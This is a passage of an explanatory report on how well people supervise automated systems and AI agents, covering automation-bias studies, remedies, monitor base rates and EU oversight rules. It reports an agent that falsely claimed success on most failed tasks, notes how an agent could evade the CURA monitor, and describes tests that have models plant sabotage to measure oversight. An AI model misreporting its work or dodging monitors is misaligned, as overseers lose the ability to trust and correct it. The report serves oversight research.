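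Training helped when the later failure was of the same kind. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students a similar task, and the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the start of the session for half of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen the early failure regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses but kept checking almost everything they needed to. Nobody knows whether the habit would last through months of faultless operation.

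Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The 2012 result suggests that training can still reduce it, since two people in 44 followed the wrong advice, compared with nine.

More checking is not always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which is what the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much too low.

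Someone who has practised finding skipped files may be no better at finding invented figures. A training course for people who supervise AI agents would therefore need to include every important kind of failure, but trainers cannot include failures that nobody has thought of yet.

### Keeping people involved in the task

Another remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in the constancy experiment. Partway through, some participants monitored the engine gauges by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected more of its failures than participants who had used it throughout. The manual period may have reminded them what a fault looks like, or reminded them to look at the gauges. However, this remedy requires people to do the work themselves, perhaps when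 they are busy with something else.

In a 1982 study, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens asked people to monitor a simulated system and detect changes in how it responded to its controls. People who had practised by controlling the system were better at detecting the changes than people who had practised by monitoring it. Controlling a system probably helps people form a more accurate mental model of how it works. MITRE, an American research organisation, reviewed failure-detection research and described a similar idea from 1976, that people make errors in detecting and handling failures when their mental model does not match reality.

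Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tried to give supervisors some of a controller's knowledge without giving them control. Suppose a controller uses a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target, and pushes it further the further away the target is. If r is the target's position, y the cursor's position, u the joystick's position and K a constant, then

u = K(r − y), so r = y + u/K

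A supervisor who knows both y and u can work out where the controller is heading before the cursor gets there, while one who knows only y has to wait for the cursor to get near the target. In a simulation that included a human reaction delay, adding u reduced the typical error in estimating the target's position by 30%.

Ten people watched a cursor follow one of three moving targets and pressed a key to show which one. A person playing the part of the automation controlled the cursor with a joystick. Participants identified the right target 88.3% of the time when they rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the controller's, 84.7% when they could only see the second joystick move, and 86.6% when they had neither cue. Only the difference between touch and sight was statistically significant, so the study is not good evidence that touch is better than the cursor display alone. Some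 participants found the visible joystick distracting, and the controller followed the target least accurately in the sight condition, which made that condition harder. Participants did not have to detect a failure, but working out what a system is aiming at would help a supervisor notice that it has the wrong goal.

Being involved in a task seems to help people notice an error only if they do the part that goes wrong. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of the life-support aid. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of repairs, and the third also carried out the repairs once the student approved. When the diagnosis was wrong, 43%, 50% and 36% of students followed it, respectively, with no significant difference between the versions. Students who did the repairs themselves were no more likely to question the diagnosis. But 13 of the 14 students who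 had to diagnose the same fault without an aid got it right.

An organisation that wants its staff to notice errors in an agent's analysis should therefore have them do some of the analysis. Clicking "approve" or filing the finished report doesn't involve them in it. Similarly, the Volvo drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the others.

### Saying in advance what should happen

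People can also prepare to notice deviations by stating what they expect. Before an approach, airline pilots brief each other on the planned route, altitudes and speeds. During the flight they also make callouts, such as when the aircraft is about to reach its assigned altitude. If the briefing specified where the aircraft will start to descend, both pilots can check whether it does so there.

People need to form their own expectation before they see what the system produces. The students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow had seen the aid's diagnosis before they looked at the flow, and seem to have remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. A person checking an agent's billing program could avoid this by writing down the correct balance for a few examples before running the code, although this takes some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

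The evidence for briefings and callouts is mostly indirect. Callouts depend on pilots making them on time, and the crews Berman observed often made the altitude call late or left it out. A briefing can also repeat a programming error. If pilots read their plan from an incorrectly programmed flight computer, the aircraft will do what they said it would.

A display can show people what a system is expected to do, so they don't have to remember it. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), participants supervised simulated robots on a map that showed each robot's planned path. Every five seconds, a robot began to veer 15 degrees off its path. If the participant did not redirect it within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped.

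The typical participant watching three robots stepped in before any robot could correct itself, but when there were six, the robots corrected themselves first in about 18% of cases. The planned paths on the map therefore seem to have been enough for a small group of robots but not for a larger one. The researchers did not test a map without planned paths, so they could not measure how much the paths helped.

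Planned and actual behaviour are harder to show side by side when the work is text or code. The redesigned agent trace that listed a task's requirements did not help people catch more wrong answers.

### Marking changes and departures from the plan

When there is too much to watch, software can point out where something has changed. Bahodi and colleagues also tested a version of their display that showed an orange warning icon beside the name of any robot that left its path. With six robots, the warnings helped people respond about 2.1 seconds faster, and the median number of robots that stopped completely fell from two to zero. With three robots, people responded about one second faster.

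These results come from 21 people in sessions of two and a half minutes. The warnings were always correct, and a deviation occurred every five seconds, so participants had no reason to ignore the warnings or stop paying attention.

van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, studied people who return to a system after an interruption. Their 22 students supervised a simulated ship that used its thrusters to stay in one place. They had to watch nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power. In some conditions, an arrow appeared beside any value that had risen or fallen significantly within five seconds, and it stayed there. At the end of each scenario, a loud alarm told the students to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach".

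| Condition | Correct without arrows | Correct with arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout | 80% | 70% |
| Did another task for the last two minutes | 58% | 78% |

The arrows made up for the accuracy that students lost after an interruption and shortened their average response time from 26 to 24 seconds. Students who had watched throughout needed only about 15 seconds and did not benefit from the arrows. Their accuracy was lower with the arrows, though not significantly, and their mental effort was slightly higher.

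That suggests showing such markers when someone returns to a system and hiding them otherwise. An arrow would presumably never appear for a value that rose slowly enough to stay below the limit in every five-second period. Because an alarm signaled when students should respond, the study tested how well they understood a situation, not whether they would have noticed a problem unprompted.

A more ambitious approach is to compare events with a plan. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes software assistants built for people in charge of army units with hundreds of members or small teams of robots. The plan listed each member's tasks and some of their expected effects, so the software could report when a member was late or out of position. Whether an event mattered could depend on the plan.

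Reporting every such departure would have overwhelmed the user, because one late vehicle can make others late, and each of them gets later by the minute. The software therefore estimated each alert's value to the user before issuing it. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts to be unwanted, which is a good result but does not show how many important events the software failed to report. The approach also requires a plan detailed enough for software to check, and few people write one before giving an AI agent a task.

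### CURA, an alarm for computer-use agents

Asking an agent whether it succeeded is the easiest way to monitor it, but can be very unreliable. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as a spreadsheet and a web browser. It failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those it finished by claiming success. It never declared that it had failed.

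The agent succeeded in 80.3% of all runs and in 80.7% of the runs where it claimed success, so users could learn almost nothing from the claim about whether a run had succeeded. The agent's reasoning was more revealing. In one run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and then reported that the task was done.

CURA is a separate program that watches for signs of trouble without asking the agent anything. At each step it measures six things, including how often the agent writes phrases such as "not working", how much text it produces, and how far the new screen differs from what usually comes next in successful runs. It expresses each measurement relative to its normal value and adds them up to give a score, S. It then keeps a running total, W:

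new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + S − 0.5)

Ordinary steps score around zero, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. A series of suspicious steps pushes the total up, and CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The threshold was 16.97 at one of the settings tested. If every step scored 2.5, the total would rise by 2 each time and set off the alarm at the ninth step.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for raising an alarm using only successful runs, so they do not need a collection of known failures. They first choose a limit on false alarms, such as 10% of successful runs. Then they try thresholds on held-out successful runs, from highest to lowest. At each threshold they count the alarms and test statistically whether the true false-alarm rate is below the limit. They stop when a threshold fails the test and use the last one that passed.

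The test is deliberately cautious. With 100 runs and a limit of 10%, a threshold would pass only if it caused four alarms or fewer. Five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time even if the true rate were 10%, and the method accepts a risk of only 5%. The actual false-alarm rates were accordingly lower than the limits:

| Chosen limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
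| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% |

These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 or 1.4 in every row. Lowering the threshold makes CURA report failures more often, but does not improve its ability to distinguish failures from successes. With the 10% limit, half of the detected failures set off the alarm at least 31 steps before the run ended, which left time to intervene.

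Much of the signal is that failing runs last longer. A simple alarm based on the number of steps detected 34% of failures with the 10% limit, compared with 41% for CURA on runs not used to set its threshold. The size of CURA's advantage is uncertain because there were only 71 failures, all from one agent.

CURA is weakest when an agent fails quickly and without obviously unusual behavior. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks. This is because the alarm depends on a running total of scores. To set it off within five steps, an agent would have to average about 3.9 per step, which means behaving very strangely from the start.

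It also cannot detect a bad plan that the agent carries out well. In one document-editing task, the agent faithfully followed a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. Given the right content, it scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

The threshold also depends on the agent. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a stronger planning model without resetting the threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. An agent trying to avoid detection could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases.

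An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. In another test, CURA called a more capable AI model to correct the agent. The alarm went off in 38 of 70 tasks that the agent had previously failed, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. Some of these would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Because a model responded to the alarm, the test does not show whether a person given the same alarm would have found the problem.

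### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when deviations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are deviations. A monitor that detects 90% of deviations and wrongly flags 1% of normal actions will raise nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are deviations, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

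share of alarms that are real = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Improving the detection rate hardly changes the result. If the monitor caught all 10 deviations, 9% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

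The same applies to CURA. With the 10% limit, it raised alarms in about 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so around 60% of its alarms were real. But the agent failed in one run out of five. If it had failed in one run out of 100, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made only 6% of alarms real.

A person who dismisses every alarm from the monitor in the first example is right 92% of the time, and each false alarm makes the next one easier to dismiss. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. A correct alarm can also seem false if it comes too soon. Bahodi and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers trusted a skid warning less when more of its warnings came early, perhaps because the drivers could not yet see any danger.

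Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). False alarms most obviously reduce compliance, and missed alarms reduce reliance, though researchers disagree about how separate the two are. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens et al., 2015) reports that earlier work on alerting systems had found that false alarms cause more problems than misses.

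A monitor whose alarms are 92% false can still be well worth having. At two minutes each, someone could investigate all 109 alarms in under four hours, whereas checking all 10,000 actions would take more than 330. Deviations are also far more common among the alarms than in the full record, which should help reviewers catch them, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are very rare. It would make sense to tell reviewers in advance that most alarms will be false, since they may otherwise conclude after the first 20 false alarms that the monitor is broken. It would also make sense to judge reviewers on whether they investigated each alarm properly.

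### Monitoring the monitor

A monitor with few false alarms creates the opposite problem, because people come to assume that no alarm means no fault. In the 2008 experiment, the aid raised nine correct alarms in a row and then missed a fault, which most of the students who had never seen it fail also overlooked. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students with the most reliable alarms caught only about half of the malfunctions that the alarms missed. Adding a monitor therefore gives the supervisor a second automated system to supervise, and that system gives no signal when it misses a fault.

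In the example with 10,000 actions, the monitor misses one deviation, which a supervisor who looks only at alarms will never see. Random checks won't help much either, since someone who examined 100 of the roughly 9,900 actions without an alarm would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Checking 100 actions could easily reveal nothing wrong even if the monitor had stopped working altogether.

Planting known deviations is a more efficient test. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted deviations, its true detection rate for deviations like these is probably between 83% and 94%. But the planted deviations have to resemble real ones. CURA, for example, would do well on long, floundering runs and badly on short, confident failures. The test also needs repeating whenever the agent changes.

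The monitor should also have its own source of information. The alarm on the Royal Majesty's autopilot failed because it compared two positions that depended on the same faulty method. A monitor that checks an agent's summary against the agent's own log can fail in the same way.

### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

| Remedy | Best evidence | Strength | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
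| Training with real failures | 18% overlooked the first missed alarm, against 80% with a warning only; 4.5% followed wrong advice, against 20.4% | Good for failures of the same kind, over a few hours | Did not protect against a different kind of failure |
| Returning the task to the person at intervals | People detected more failures after 10 minutes of manual work | Moderate | The person has to do the work, and must do the part that can go wrong |
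| Feeling the automation's control movements | 88.3% correct by touch, 86.6% without | Weak: 10 people, no significant difference | Did not test detection of failures |
| Briefings and callouts | Reasoning about how people notice; pilots often omit callouts | Weak | The stated expectation may be wrong |
| Showing planned and actual behaviour together | People corrected three robots quickly, but were slower with six | Weak: no comparison without the plan | Needs a plan that can be displayed |
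| Marking recent changes | 78% correct after an interruption, against 58% | Moderate after interruptions; no benefit otherwise | May miss slow changes |
| Alerts for departures from a plan | About 2 seconds faster with six robots, and fewer complete stops | Moderate, with alerts that were never false | Needs a detailed plan |
| Automatic monitoring of an agent's behaviour (CURA) | Detected 42% of failures with 6.6% false alarms | Moderate for long failing runs; untested with human supervisors | Misses quick failures and bad plans |

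## What can a human supervisor be relied on to catch?

A supervisor who notices 40% of an agent's deviations is useful, but the other 60% still take effect unless a colleague catches them. How much that matters depends on how many deviations there are and whether the 40% was measured or guessed.

### How many deviations get through

If an agent takes N actions, a share p of them are deviations, and the supervisor notices a share H of the deviations, then

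missed deviations = N × p × (1 − H)

Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is a deviation, for a total of 10 deviations a day. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A supervisor who detects 40% of deviations, close to the rate volunteers achieved in the coding study, notices four and misses six.

H also depends on how many actions go unreviewed. A supervisor who reviews one action in five and notices 40% of the deviations among those detects only 8% of all deviations and misses about nine a day. Reviewing all 10,000 daily actions at 10 seconds each would take almost 28 hours, so one person could not do it.

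A more reliable agent deviates less often, but the supervisor may also notice a smaller share of its deviations. The table shows what happens when an agent goes from 10 deviations a day to one.

| Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Missed per day before | Missed per day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 6 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 |

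Misses fall tenfold only if the supervisor still catches the same share of deviations. In the last row they rise slightly, which is possible only if the supervisor caught more than 90% of deviations before the agent improved. Few people in the studies of AI agents came near that rate, so a more reliable agent is nearly always the better choice. But the benefit can be lost if the employer responds by giving the agent more work. With ten times as many actions, the supervisor in the second row would miss nine deviations a day, more than before the improvement.

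Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A likely reason is that the second system's errors were easier to pick out for review.

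### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 60% of deviations, and their misses are independent, together they miss 36%. In the example, a second reviewer would reduce missed deviations from six a day to 3.6.

But some deviations are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose each reviewer notices 75% of the deviations in an easy half and 5% of those in a hard half. Each still has an overall detection rate of 40%, but both now miss about 6% of the easy deviations and 90% of the hard ones. That leaves 4.8 missed deviations a day, so the second reviewer catches only half as many extra deviations as the simple calculation promised. In general,

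share that both miss = m² + v

where m is the average miss rate and v is how much that rate varies between deviations (its variance).

The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, and one person failed on 60% of the defects on average. If two such people had checked each program separately, both would have failed on about 41%, compared with 37% if all the defects had been equally hard. A second person would therefore have helped a good deal on average, but both would still have failed 84% of the time on the program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their failures would overlap more if both started from the same misleading summary.

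Reviewers may also put in less effort when they know someone else is checking. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, calls this diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with co-workers or an automated system. If sharing the work lowered each reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 23%, two reviewers together would miss about as many deviations as one working alone.

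Giving the reviewers different jobs would help more. One could work out the expected figures without seeing the agent's answer while the other reads the trace. If each noticed 75% of the half of deviations that the other found hard, and 5% of the rest, together they would miss 2.4 a day.

### Testing supervisors with planted deviations

Published detection rates are a poor guide to how well a particular team will catch deviations. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. An organisation can instead test its own supervisors with planted deviations, much as it would test an automatic monitor.

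To test what supervisors catch, someone outside the team copies real runs, changes some of the copies to include a known deviation, and mixes the copies into the review queue. Supervisors know that tests take place but not when. The organiser records which planted deviations they report, how quickly they report them, and how many normal runs they wrongly report.

The organiser must also remove the planted deviations before they can influence real decisions. In *EduPanel*, where experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, the experts changed 21% of their own ratings on items with a planted error.

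*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a test for organisations that use AI to develop AI. An organisation would instruct a model to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate test results. It would then report the percentage of these actions that its oversight caught, overall and for each type of task. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate, because the organisation would need a sealed-off copy of its working environment. It also cautions that a controlled experiment does not quite measure how effective oversight is in real work.

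Suppose supervisors catch 24 of 60 planted deviations. Their detection rate is 40%, although with only 60 tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 53%. If they also report four real deviations a day, and those are 40% of the total, then about 10 occur each day and they miss about six. This estimate works only if the planted deviations are as hard to notice as the real ones.

A clean result proves less than it seems to. If supervisors miss a share m of deviations, the chance that they miss none in 60 tests is (1 − m)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when m is 4.9%, so after a perfect score the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 5%. A handy approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests:

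| Planted deviations, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If 10 real deviations occur each day, supervisors who passed all 60 tests could still be missing as many as one every two days. This upper limit applies only to deviations like those in the tests.

Planting deviations also makes them less rare, which tends to raise the detection rate. If the organiser added 90 planted deviations a day to the 10 real ones, supervisors would encounter ten times as many as usual, and the test would probably overstate the share they notice on an ordinary day. Adding one a day would hardly change the total, but 60 tests would take 60 working days.

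Another option is to keep planting deviations permanently. Supervisors then always work with the higher rate of deviations, so the measured detection rate applies to their ordinary work, and they may also notice more real deviations. The drawbacks are that supervisors have more to review and may respond slowly to a real deviation because they mistake it for another test.

Telling supervisors what they missed may be as valuable as measuring it. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible work without examining it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

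Test results also go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. They recommend deciding in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A heavier workload or a redesigned trace would be as good a reason to repeat the test as a new model.

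### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to monitor its operation with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". It must also enable them to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. They must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

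Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it sets no minimum detection rate. The duty concerning automation bias seems especially weak, because awareness of a risk often does little to change behaviour. The Volvo drivers knew that the car could not handle some obstacles, and most of the students who had only been warned about missed alarms still overlooked the first one.

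*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with the requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can see whether a system has a stop button, but must test the people using it to learn whether they would know when to press it. Planting deviations and recording whether people notice them could provide that evidence, although Article 14 does not require it.

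The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks prevent one person from copying the other's answer, but two people who compare the same blurred image with the same suggested match may still make the same mistake. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

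None of these duties applies yet. Many were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that edits a company's code may well fall outside both groups.

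### Who is responsible for a missed deviation?

An organisation can make someone responsible for catching deviations without giving that person much chance of catching them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They measure causal responsibility with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

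causal responsibility = uncertainty about the person's action once the system's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the action beforehand

The score ranges from 0 for a person who always does what the system indicates, because the output determines the action, to 1 for a person who ignores the system. The values in between are not intuitive. For example, someone who chooses between two equally common actions and follows the system 90% of the time scores 0.47.

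Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, and an automated aid showed a red or green light. The researchers controlled how well the students and the aid could tell good items from defective ones.

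| Student's sensitivity (d′) | Aid's sensitivity (d′) | Best share of responsibility for the student | Share students actually took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

Students came close to the best balance between relying on the aid and on their own judgement, except when the aid was much better than they were. They then relied too much on themselves, and their sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone. These students would have made fewer mistakes by following the aid every time, so a supervisor who intervenes can make the results worse.

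This applies when the person and the machine judge the same thing and the machine is better at it. A supervisor often knows things the agent does not, such as what the work is for, and may be the better judge of whether it meets that purpose. The measure of causal responsibility also ignores the stakes of each action. A supervisor who steps in once a year to stop an agent from deleting a customer database would score close to zero but would be well worth employing.

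In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors is wrong and the operator ruins a tank of milk. The operator could look inside the tank first, but the trip takes 15 minutes and delays production.

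The sensor's alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could correctly judge for themselves whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. If the alert indicates that a tank is empty but the operator thinks it still contains milk, there is only a 0.2% chance that the operator is right. Flushing the tank then costs 11 shekels on average in spoiled milk and detergent, while going to look costs about 748 in lost production. The operator should therefore always obey the alert, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

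Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator had flushed a full tank. The control-room operator thought a colleague in this position bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar answers. The researchers see this as a common bias in which observers blame a person for something the situation explains.

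That is only partly fair to the managers. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask, which would have taken far less effort than a trip to the tank. The calculation did not include this option. The operator may have been right to trust the alert on average and still have missed an easy way to find out that this one was false.

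Other studies suggest that people give too little weight to what a supervisor could have done. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), observers who watched someone use an automated aid paid too little attention to the aid's abilities when they judged that person's responsibility. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor more responsible when the AI system or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. Appointing a supervisor may therefore shift blame to that person whether or not it prevents harm.

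Baum and colleagues propose that people who delegate work to an agent should be answerable for harm it causes, even if they are not to blame. Suppose an agent that handles a research leader's email declines so many meetings that one of her students no longer gets any supervision. She owes the student an explanation even if she could not have foreseen this, because she set the agent's rules and had the chance to take precautions. If her rules were reasonable and the software failed to apply them, the provider is answerable instead. This seems better than blaming whoever last clicked "approve", because it directs attention to the people who could have prevented the harm.

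### How much should organisations rely on human review?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that supervisors need to understand the system well enough, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They warn that users who lack these become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could not prevent. They want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and the organisations that use them to give supervisors time, training, authority and access to incident records.

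Meeting these conditions is sensible but does not guarantee a high detection rate. Participants in the coding study had full access to the code and no time limit, but missed more than half the defects. An organisation that followed all the recommendations would still have to measure how much its supervisors noticed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues, more pessimistically, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve request after request stop reading them, and people who no longer do the work gradually lose the skill to judge it. Companies also train models on human feedback, so future models could learn to do what careless people approve. The paper recommends pausing deliberately at important decisions, rotating supervisors between duties, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them practice that preserves their skills.

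The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly good, since testers of Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Part of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and does not show that supervising agents for months makes people miss more deviations. An organisation could test this by giving the same supervisors planted deviations every few months, with the same number and difficulty each time.

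Baum and colleagues propose setting limits before the agent starts, so that the supervisor has fewer deviations to notice. The user specifies rules, values and when the agent must stop and ask, then inspects the results and revises the rules. Suppose such limits prevent seven of the 10 daily deviations in the example. A supervisor who notices 40% of the remaining three would miss 1.8 a day. Even if these are harder to notice and the detection rate falls to 20%, the supervisor would miss 2.4, still fewer than the 3.6 that two independent reviewers would miss without limits.

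Limits work only for problems that someone has thought of, and only if the software enforces them. Baum and colleagues accept this, and say organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot yet meet these conditions. Limits are most dependable for actions that people can define precisely, such as deleting files or sending money. A rule against a plausible but wrong estimate of an admission price is much harder to write.

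Human review is also worth keeping because people may change their minds about what they want once they see what the agent has produced, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. A rule written beforehand cannot include a preference the user does not yet have, and another reviewer cannot supply it. Detection rates do not measure this benefit, because an agent that did exactly what the user first asked has not deviated.
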